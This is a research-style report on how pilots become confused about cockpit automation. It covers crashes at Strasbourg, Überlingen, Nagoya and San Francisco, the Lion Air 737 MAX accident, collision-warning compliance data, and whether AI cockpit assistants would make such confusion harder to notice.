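In a report to NASA's confidential reporting system, a crew said they were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At about 300 feet per minute, the unwanted climb from 26,500 feet would have lasted more than six minutes.

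Rushby has argued that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them. That seems right for the capture rule, but formal models contain so little psychology that they can make design look like the only cause. Hourizi and Johnson, critics whom Bredereke and Lankenau cite, point out that people tend to notice what confirms the mode they already have in mind. Rushby accepts that the method does not cover overloaded attention or recalling the wrong model. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, add that extracting an accurate mental model from a real operator is still difficult.

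### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was descending towards Strasbourg. The crew had planned to use the instrument landing system for one end of the runway and then land visually on the other. The controller warned of a delay, so they accepted an approach that gave direction and distance but no beam to guide the descent. The captain briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The controller's headings then left the aircraft to one side of the approach track, so the crew had to line up, prepare the aircraft for landing and start down almost at once.

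A320 pilots used the same knob and small display window to set the descent in two modes. The number was an angle in flight path angle mode and a rate in hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed mode. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the FAA, the US regulator, explains that "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees down, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute down. The decimal point was one of the few clues the crew had to the mode, along with a label near the number. Bredereke and Lankenau omit this difference, writing that the window showed "3.3" in both modes.

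The two settings produce very different descents. At a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,680 feet per minute. On a 3.3-degree slope, it therefore descends at roughly 850 feet per minute (14,680 × tan 3.3°). A descent of 3,300 feet per minute at the same speed is a slope of nearly 13 degrees.

The aircraft left 5,000 feet at the correct place and descended for about 45 seconds. At 3,300 feet per minute it would lose nearly 2,500 feet in that time, which fits with it hitting a mountain at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet on the normal path, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

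Investigators thought the mix-up was probable but never proved it, though later accounts often present it as fact. In *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation wrote that it could not establish the reason for the steep descent "with any degree of certainty". It considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either confused the modes or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel had a fault.

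The commission was more certain that the crew had failed to notice the descent, despite a nose-down attitude and rising speed. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They communicated little, left out many of the required callouts and skipped the checks of height against distance. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected the descent. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules didn't yet require.

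Even so, the Commission of Investigation didn't attribute everything to the crew. Its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) warned that similar lapses in cross-checking could recur "whatever the level of training may be", and asked for the target value to appear on the main flight display and for clearer units in the window. Airbus later added two zeros to the vertical speed setting, so that it appeared as "-3300".

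Johnson and Pritchett, in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested the same mix-up in a simulator. Working airline pilots flew approaches in flight path angle mode, and during one approach an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode. Ten of the 12 pilots didn't detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its path. This suggests that a crew need not be unusually careless to miss the error, though it can't show what happened over Strasbourg.

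### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed, but it wasn't doing so, as JDA Aviation Technology Solutions recounts in *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft was too high on a visual approach when the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. Because the altitude target was above the aircraft, the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it stays switched on but leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and the crew reacted too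 late to recover.

The pilots had some basis for their expectation, because the 777's autothrottle holds speed in several other modes and can even engage by itself when the aircraft gets too slow. It does neither in hold mode. A pilot could therefore make at least two mistakes. They might not notice that the autothrottle has gone into hold, or they might read "hold" correctly and still believe that the system will add power if needed. Better displays could help with the first mistake, but the second requires better knowledge or a different design.

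The pilots at San Francisco thought the automation was controlling the thrust when they were controlling it themselves. In their 2015 review of accidents and incidents involving autothrottle mode confusion, Silva and Hansman call this kind of gap between the crew's mental model and the system's state a "divergence". The accident doesn't demonstrate authority confusion, because the pilots could have made this mistake about control even if they knew who had the right to set the thrust.

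### What pilots look at

Accident reports cover only flights that went wrong. To find out how pilots cope more generally, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested them in simulators. Their study, published in 1994, had 20 Boeing 737-300 pilots fly a scenario with tasks chosen to test their understanding of the automation. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of modes or from gaps in their knowledge of how the system worked, and these difficulties tended to appear in abnormal situations when time was short.

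Sarter and Woods later ran a full-mission study on the more automated A320. Surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to step in late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggested this was because the aircraft did more on its own and its systems were more closely linked.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulator flight. The pilots looked at height, speed and other basic flight data far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, and they missed changes the automation made. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) cites an earlier report on this research, in which pilots spent under 5 percent of their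 viewing time on the mode display. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40 percent of changes on the display, even though a green box highlights them.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot and found that a light showing whether the capture was armed would prevent surprises, provided the pilot checked it before every action, but real pilots don't check displays that reliably.

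Polson and Javaux, whom Albano and colleagues cite, argue that pilots learn to confirm a mode from indirect cues, such as moving thrust levers or a change in the aircraft's pitch. This may be sensible, because it usually works and saves time, but it works badly when two modes begin in the same way. At Strasbourg, the nose would have dropped and the aircraft would have started down in either mode, so the start of the descent would not have shown the crew which mode was active.

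### How often it happens

Several aviation articles report that airline pilots experience about two mode confusions a year. The figure comes from a survey of 145 pilots by Albano and colleagues, who adapted questions from a European study by De Boer and Dekker. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions gives the figure without naming the survey, and Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* mistakenly credits it to the researcher Joris Field.

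The 145 pilots answered an anonymous online questionnaire in June 2021. They reported an average of 2.01 (±0.40) mode confusions in their last year of flying. A third reported none, about half reported one to three, and one reported more than 20.

The sample limits how far this figure applies. Albano and colleagues recruited volunteers through an airline crew association and message groups, so pilots who had been confused may have been more likely to respond. About 81 percent of the volunteers flew the Boeing 737. Airbus pilots reported fewer events than Boeing pilots, but too few Airbus pilots took part for the comparison to mean much.

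Pilots with less experience reported more confusion. Twelve percent of those with under 4,000 flight hours reported going a year without any, compared with 53 percent of those with over 12,000. Experience may prevent confusion, but it could also make pilots less likely to notice or admit it.

Eighty-nine percent of respondents said confusion was more likely in the control of height and speed than in lateral navigation. They had the most trouble with vertical navigation, in which the flight management system manages a whole climb or descent. For a descent, the system calculates a path using the forecast winds. If there is an unexpected tailwind, it lets the speed rise to stay on the path. If that would take the aircraft too fast, the system leaves the path to limit the speed. The crew then sees the aircraft drift above its planned descent although nobody has touched anything.

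An older analysis by Vakil and colleagues, which Albano and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in 300 voluntary safety reports. It classed 184 of them as problems with mode awareness, and nearly 63 percent of those involved height and speed. Some of the survey's answers are less convincing. Alpha floor, an Airbus function that adds full thrust when the aircraft risks stalling, came fourth among the modes pilots found hardest to understand. It received 21 votes, but only about 15 of the pilots flew an Airbus.

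Most respondents said their latest confusion hadn't affected the flight. Forty had to correct the vertical path, and 12 had an unstable approach or had to abandon the landing. In 81 percent of cases the pilots noticed the confusion themselves, and in most of the others a colleague pointed it out. Alerts revealed it in two cases and air traffic control in none.

Albano and colleagues conclude that these lapses are usually brief and quickly corrected. However, pilots can only report confusion they discovered. In Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, the experimenter knew the true mode throughout, and most pilots missed the error until it mattered. A survey might therefore underestimate how often pilots are confused, and would make confusion look easier to catch than it is.

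### Does AI change the nature of the confusion?

Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) argue in *Training Challenges in Human* that AI will make confusion harder to notice. They describe classical automation surprises as "often discrete and identifiable", whereas confusion about AI "may persist unnoticed" until the safety margin has shrunk. The two main reasons they give are that AI outputs are probabilistic and that pilots can't see the reasoning behind them. A pilot may therefore be unsure both what the system is doing and why.

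Ziakkas and colleagues use this argument to call for changes in training. Their conceptual paper describes a qualitative method but reports no participants or data, so the claim is a hypothesis, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

The contrast with older automation is the weakest part. The crew that climbed to 28,500 feet was confused for over six minutes and learned of its confusion from a controller. The crew at Strasbourg may never have learned of theirs. Wang and Pinto describe a logical model of a pilot who doesn't know the aircraft's state and is unaware of not knowing it. The model is applied to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. They say this lack of awareness is increasingly common in aviation, and they are writing about conventional automation.

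"Probabilistic" can mean that a system may give different answers to the same input, or that it attaches a confidence level to its answer. The first meaning doesn't fit a fixed network like PilotEye's. Ziakkas and colleagues also have in mind systems that keep learning in operation, which EASA would bar from safety-related use. Their argument may apply better to future systems than to those closest to approval.

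Variable answers don't necessarily cause confusion as Bredereke and Lankenau define it. A pilot who knows that the system might recommend either of two airports has a mental model that allows both, so neither answer contradicts it. But the pilot must keep several possibilities in mind, which can lead to mistakes when the workload is high. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore recommend making systems deterministic, or at least making them announce each choice.

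The argument from opacity is more persuasive. Older autopilots weren't transparent to pilots either, and the capture rule that Degani and Heymann describe was in no manual. But Degani and Heymann could work out the rule, and Rushby's program could search every state of a simplified autopilot for a mismatch. Nobody can do the same with the millions of parameters in a trained network.

AI may also remove the pilot's means of checking. An autopilot's display shows the current mode to any pilot who reads and understands it, and a wrong mode eventually shows up in the height or speed. Suppose an AI system recommends Airport B because it has wrongly assessed the state of the runway at Airport A. The pilot knows what the system is doing and has full authority to refuse, but every instrument reads normally on the way to B and nothing reveals the error. This comes closer to over-reliance on advice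 and isn't mode or authority confusion, but it could well persist unnoticed in the way that Ziakkas and colleagues fear.

An experiment could test their claim. Crews would fly the same diversion with different versions of an assistant, each making the same planted error equally often. The versions would differ in whether they show their reasoning and whether their answers are fixed or varied. Researchers would time how long each crew takes to notice the error. They would also pause the simulator periodically to ask what the crew thinks the assistant is doing and why, since people can't report confusion they haven't noticed. A conventional system with a mode display would be the comparison.

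If crews took longer to catch the error with the opaque or variable versions than with the conventional system, that would be evidence for Ziakkas and colleagues' claim. Similar times would suggest that the monitoring problem with AI is much the same as with earlier automation.

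## Collision warnings against controller instructions

Accident investigators have described two clear examples of authority confusion, one over Japan in 2001 and one over Germany in 2002. In each case, a controller told a crew to descend while the aircraft's collision avoidance system was commanding a climb. The crew had no clear rule about which to obey and followed the controller. The collision avoidance systems were conventional automation. The evidence comes from accident investigations, press reports, radar records and an experiment, none of which involved AI.

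### How the system works

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. (ICAO's name for it is ACAS.) BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the Überlingen collision, describes the version that both aircraft had on board:

1. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of other aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude.
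2. Every second, TCAS recalculates how long remains until the two aircraft are closest.
3. At high altitude, it issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The crew should look for it but not manoeuvre yet.
4. At about 35 seconds, if the vertical gap will be too small, TCAS issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb". The pilot flying should disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds, aiming for 1,500 feet per minute.
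5. TCAS keeps checking. It may call for 2,500 feet per minute, ease the manoeuvre or reverse its direction. Once the danger is over, it announces "clear of conflict".

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. At Überlingen, the aircraft were only about 50 feet apart in height, and TCAS instructed the lower one to descend. Coordinated advisories protect both aircraft if both crews comply, but a pilot who does the opposite of an advisory is probably heading for the same height as the other aircraft.

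### Suruga Bay, 2001

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo converged with a DC-10 of the same airline arriving from South Korea. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the conflict but mistakenly ordered the 747, rather than the DC-10, to descend.

TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747 pilot kept descending. SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022) and a related SKYbrary account explain that the pilot could see the DC-10's contrail and believed the controller had taken the whole traffic situation into account. The DC-10 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. After 15 seconds, TCAS instructed the DC-10 to descend faster, and its crew deployed the speed brakes.

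The 747 and the DC-10 passed within about 10 metres of each other, according to Jeziorski, a journalist who covered the event at the time. The 747's last-moment avoiding action injured 100 people on board. SKYbrary credits that manoeuvre with preventing the collision, while a trade press report (Fullbrook, 2002) credits the DC-10 pilot.

The 747 pilot reasoned sensibly but couldn't have known that the controller had addressed the wrong aircraft. Sekigawa (2002), in *Japan Debates TCAS When Controllers Err*, writes that the official report cited human error, panic, confusion and inadequate training. Fullbrook adds that the Japanese investigators wanted international rules to give collision avoidance commands priority over controllers' instructions. By the time the press reported this request, the same kind of conflict between a collision warning and a controller's instruction had killed 71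 people in Germany.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. A colleague was on a rest break, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. The Zurich controller was busy at a second workstation, handling a delayed Airbus.

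The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command, while the pilot in the left-hand seat flew. A copilot with no duties on that flight sat behind them.

| Seconds to collision | TCAS | Controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory to both | | Have already seen the Boeing | Captain alone at the controls, first officer out of his seat |
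| 43 | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Instructor orders the descent | |
| 36 | Tupolev: climb. Boeing: descend | | Begin descending | Captain disconnects the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | | | Copilot points out the climb command. Instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | | Repeats the instruction | Acknowledge it and descend faster | |
| 22 | Boeing: increase descent | | | Descend faster |
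| 13 | | Misses the Boeing's radio call | | Report a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | Tupolev: increase climb | | Copilot repeats the command. Descent continues | |
| 0 | | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

TCAS could reverse its commands only if the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart in altitude. Both were descending at almost the same rate, with less than 100 feet between them vertically, so TCAS kept issuing climb commands to the Tupolev.

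The controller needed 1,000 feet between the aircraft and tried to create it by moving one of them. The controller could not see from the ground that TCAS had issued any commands. When the Tupolev started down, the problem looked solved, and the controller turned back to the Airbus. Official procedures also required controllers to disregard TCAS when separating traffic.

The Boeing crew followed the TCAS command to descend and could expect the other aircraft to climb or stay level. They took 23 seconds to report the descent, partly because the captain was working alone and the frequency was busy.

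The Tupolev's instructor had received an urgent instruction to descend that mentioned the traffic, and the descent had already begun. The controller then repeated the instruction, placed the other aircraft on the wrong side, and gave its height as 36,000 feet, which made descending look safe. The BFU suggests that the instructor may have trusted controllers highly, had reservations about TCAS, or not known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way, but it could not determine which. It concluded that the crew would probably have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

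The crew knew what TCAS was commanding but disagreed about which command took priority, so this wasn't mode confusion. The copilot questioned the descent, but the instructor had decided without consulting the others, and the BFU describes a steep difference in authority between them.

### What the rules ranked first

The instructor's belief was less clearly wrong under the rules of the time. The Tupolev's manual described looking out and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an "additional instrument". One of its tables listed the response to a climb advisory as a recommendation, but the manual also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots not to delay or modify their response to an advisory when the two conflicted.

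ICAO's documents weren't much clearer. One operating procedure described TCAS as an aid and let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory appeared in an annex of mainly technical specifications, where few pilots would look. The Boeing operator's material was more consistent, but it also left the final decision to the captain.

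The crews also had different experience with advisories. The Boeing pilots had rehearsed them in a simulator. The Tupolev pilots had passed a course with 40 hours of theory and 8 hours of practical work, but their operator had no simulator with TCAS, and neither of the two pilots at the controls had ever received a real advisory.

In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* dates ICAO's change to November 2003. In May 2004, the BFU also asked for uniform rules and an explicit ban on manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. US airliners with more than 30 seats had been required to carry TCAS since the end of 1993, so pilots had flown with it for about ten years before ICAO settled whether advisories took precedence over controllers' instructions.

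According to the flight-operations blog OPSGROUP, pilots must now follow an advisory unless doing so would expose them to a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. The Swiss regulator FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025) confirms that this duty applies even against a controller's instructions. Together with the procedures for returning to the controller's clearance afterwards, these TCAS rules cover all four questions that a complete hierarchy must address.

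### How often pilots comply

Pilots don't reliably follow the rule, even though it is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed 12 months of radar data from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could grade the pilots' responses to 1,032 of them.

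By a strict measure called Method A, pilots had followed 38 percent of the advisories correctly after eight seconds and were flying the wrong way in 34 percent. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, repeats both figures, as does OPSGROUP.

The 34 percent is probably far too high. About nine in ten of these "opposite" responses were to commands to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues this command. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then slows the climb at the expected rate, about 480 feet per minute each second. Three seconds later the aircraft is still climbing at roughly 1,050 feet per minute, which Method A can count as the wrong direction even though the pilot responded correctly.

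Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added Method B, which allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration. It put correct responses at 55 percent, weak ones at 31, no response at 9 and opposite ones at 1. (This result covers 894 advisories, so the two methods aren't perfectly comparable.)

Compliance was worse for the kind of command the Tupolev crew received. Even by Method B, pilots correctly followed only 85 of 270 climb and descend advisories at eight seconds. They responded weakly to 104, did not respond to 63, and moved the wrong way in nine. In the few close encounters, aircraft generally passed further apart when pilots followed these commands. For descend advisories, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots complied (only four cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (only two).

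Radar can't show why a pilot didn't comply. Some may have trusted the controller, some may have had the other aircraft in sight, and others may have reacted slowly. Gaps in training could partly explain it. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise advisories that take them through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 percent of the time.

In experiments, too, the compliance rate depends on how compliance is defined. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs.

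The radar data also suggest mode confusion. Over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights reported a TCAS mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. Other aircraft still appear on the display in this mode, so a crew can easily assume that the collision protection is working.

### When the autopilot flies the advisory

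Airbus has responded to slow and incorrect pilot reactions by letting the autopilot fly the avoidance maneuver. 50SKYSHADES's *risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the company equipped the A380 and A350 to enter the commanded climb or descent without pilot action. Airbus calls the function AP/FD TCAS, for autopilot and flight director. The autopilot flies the advisory if it is on; otherwise, the pilot follows the flight director by hand.

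With this function and the autopilot on, the aircraft flies the avoidance manoeuvre automatically unless the pilot stops it. The pilot supervises, checking that the aircraft is moving in the right direction and fast enough, and must be ready to take over if it isn't. On older aircraft, the manoeuvre happens only if the pilot flies it, and the correct first step is to disconnect the autopilot. With this function, disconnecting the autopilot stops the automatic response.

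The function might not have saved the Tupolev. Its crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control to obey the controller in the same second that TCAS issued the climb command. A flight director could have shown them how to climb, but they already knew about the command and had decided not to follow it.

Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time spent in compliance during crossing climbs, where the pilot's aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. They give no reason in their abstract. Perhaps pilots intervene because their aircraft seems to be flying towards the danger.

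### Would the same rule suit AI?

The experience with TCAS is a good reason to decide whose instructions take priority before an AI assistant enters service, but it gives much weaker support for ranking the assistant above people. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision. It argued for following TCAS because a crew with seconds left has no better information.

That reasoning depends on TCAS being narrow. It deals with one danger and commands only vertical manoeuvres. Choosing an airport for a diversion involves many more factors, some of which only the captain may know about, and pilots usually have minutes to decide.

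TCAS also has fixed logic that people can inspect, so the BFU could list the conditions for a reversal and explain why TCAS didn't issue one. Investigators can't do this with a trained network, so they would find it harder to tell whether a crew was right to reject its advice.

The global rule also helps each crew predict what the other will do. Obeying TCAS is valuable partly because the other crew is obeying it too. That reason may not apply to an AI assistant's advice. When an assistant recommends a diversion, usually no other crew is relying on the captain to accept it.

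An AI traffic detector such as PilotEye is closer to TCAS, because it deals with a single danger and the crew may have only seconds to respond. But it can spot a glider without a transponder, which TCAS cannot detect or coordinate with. If TCAS commanded a descent while the camera showed a glider below, the pilot would have to follow the TCAS command unless the glider was the greater danger, and would have about five seconds to decide.

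## When pilot and automation act on the controls at the same time

In the Überlingen collision, the collision avoidance system issued a climb command but did not move the controls, so the Tupolev's crew determined its flight path. An autopilot moves the control surfaces itself, and on some aircraft it continues to do so while a pilot pushes the controls the other way. Most of the evidence on such conflicts comes from investigations of accidents involving conventional automation. The evidence on AI consists of little more than a conceptual paper about future fighter aircraft.

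### Four ways to take over

The cleanest way to take over is to press the disconnect button, which on most airliners is on the control wheel or stick. The pilot then needs to know that the autopilot has gone off and what state it left the aircraft in. It may have been holding a badly balanced aircraft steady, in which case the pilot now has to counteract the imbalance. The autothrottle usually has its own disconnect button, so it may still be setting the thrust.

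A pilot can also overpower the autopilot by pushing or pulling against it. In some designs, enough force disconnects it. In others, the pilot controls one surface while the autopilot keeps moving another, or the autopilot resumes as soon as the pilot lets go. The pilot needs to know which of these will happen, and it can differ between modes of the same autopilot.

Pilots often switch off one part of the automation while another stays active. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes this on Air France Flight 072, a Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti at night in 1993 with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. Late in the approach, the automation began a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand, without switching off the autothrottle, and landed. During the landing, the lever for the left outboard engine slipped from the pilot's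 hand and moved to full forward thrust while other engines were in reverse. The aircraft veered off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon, with four minor injuries.

Finally, the pilot can let an automatic system finish what it has begun, as Airbus pilots do when the autopilot flies a collision avoidance manoeuvre. The pilot stays in charge only if they know what the system will do next, when it will stop and how to stop it sooner.

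### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board. While flying by hand, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around. The lever is just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot's fingers move in the same direction to trigger it as to reduce thrust.

Two surfaces on the A300's tail control its pitch. The elevators move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, which moves more slowly and trims the aircraft, balancing it so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone. If the stabiliser moves far enough in one direction, the elevators can't fully counteract it.

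The timeline below comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account.

| Seconds after the go lever | Pilots | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever at about 1,070 feet | Thrust rises and the flight director changes to go-around mode |
| 5–7 | Captain points out the mistake and says "disengage it" | Go-around mode stays on |
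| 13 | One of the pilots switches on both autopilots while the first officer is pushing the wheel forward | The autopilots also go into go-around mode and begin trimming nose up |
| 15 | First officer apparently presses the trim switch | The switch does nothing while an autopilot is on |
| 18–25 | Captain says to push down, then says that go-around mode is on | The stabiliser keeps moving |
| About 31 | First officer is still pushing | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit |
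| 44 | First officer disconnects both autopilots at about 700 feet | The stabiliser stays at its limit |
| 46 | First officer says, "I still cannot push it down" | |
| 52 | | Stall protection adds thrust, which pitches the nose up further |
| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | The aircraft climbs steeply |
| 86 | | Already stalled, the aircraft peaks at about 1,730 feet and dives |
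| 100 | Crash beside the runway, killing 264 people | |

For half a minute, the first officer and the autopilots were flying two different manoeuvres. At first the aircraft seemed to be responding to the first officer, because the elevators cancelled out the stabiliser and the descent resumed. But the first officer's pushing on the controls hid the problem and made it worse, since the autopilots responded with more nose-up trim.

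The crew disconnected the autopilots too late to solve this. They had 56 seconds left, but they needed to trim the stabiliser back and apparently didn't know it had moved. When the captain took over, he used the trim switch only intermittently.

The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, because he told the first officer so twice. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission suggests three explanations for why he still gave instructions to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may have known they were on but thought the first officer had since cancelled go-around mode. Or he may have known that the autopilots were on and still in go-around mode, but believed that a pilot could overpower them, as his experience on the Boeing 747 could have led him to think. The first two would be mode confusion, while the third would be authority confusion, because the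 captain would have been wrong about whose command governed the aircraft. The commission couldn't determine which explanation was correct.

### Missing knowledge or bad design?

One way to separate the role of the crew's understanding from that of the aircraft's design is to ask whether a crew that understood the A300 would have survived, and whether a better design would have saved this crew.

A crew that understood the aircraft would probably have survived. According to the FAA, investigators believed that pilots who fully understood the override would have disconnected the autopilots and flown by hand. The A300's manual did caution that the autopilot would keep trimming against a pilot who counteracted it, and that this could be dangerous in go-around mode.

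But the manual was hard to learn from. It described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot and elsewhere told pilots not to use it on an autopilot that was working normally, but didn't explain how to tell the difference. Its instructions for leaving go-around mode were also incomplete. Pilots had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, and pressing the button for land mode did nothing. If they selected only a vertical mode, the words "go around" disappeared from the display while part of go-around mode stayed active.

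The crew's training had similar gaps. The first officer's simulator record had a tick beside an item on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the investigators couldn't establish what the instructor had taught. The captain's training checklist didn't include the item. According to French and Taiwanese officials, the simulator he used didn't reproduce the override in go-around mode.

A better design that already existed would also have saved the crew. No amount of force on the control wheel disconnected the A300's autopilot in go-around mode, although 15 kilograms was enough in most other modes. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that let force on the wheel disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission concluded that this would have prevented the dangerous trim at Nagoya. Airbus had labelled the modification "recommended" instead of "mandatory",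 so China Airlines planned to install it when a flight control computer next needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the accident.

By then Airbus had known about the problem for years. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews had pushed against an autopilot that was trimming nose up. In the 1991 incident, at Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It climbed and stalled four times before the crew recovered. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still on, although it had disconnected.

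The crew at Nagoya also had no effective warning that the stabiliser was moving. Two wheels beside the centre console turned as it moved, but the cockpit was dark and the pilots were looking ahead. Airbus had originally included a sound to signal stabiliser movement. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command.

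The FAA's description of the Japanese investigation as focusing primarily on crew error seems unfair, because half of the 12 causes the investigation lists involve the aircraft's design, its manual or the handling of the modification. Either better knowledge or better design could have prevented the accident, but better design would have been more dependable, because the modification would have worked even if the pilots had never heard of it. Knowledge would have helped only if they had remembered a rare exception within about half a minute, at night, close to the ground.

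### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Its crew had no description of the function that was opposing their control inputs, whereas the Nagoya crew had a warning, though it was badly written.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically trimmed the stabiliser nose down. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted, and a high angle-of-attack reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

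The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the cycle in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, and the pilot could stop or reverse this with a trim switch on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed down again. Pulling back on the control column interrupted other nose-down electric trim on the 737 but didn't stop MCAS. The pilot could keep MCAS off only by using a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim motor.

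On Flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS first activated after the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. When they retracted them, the nose-down trimming resumed. A crew that had read about MCAS might have connected the trimming to the flaps.

Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it, often holding the trim switch for three to nine seconds, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed for one to four seconds at a time and had to pull harder and harder on the column, eventually with about 46 kilograms of force. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

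The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew who had no more information about MCAS. Their captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards they reported speed and altitude warnings, but didn't mention the stall warning or that they had used the cutout switches, so the next crew took off without knowing either.

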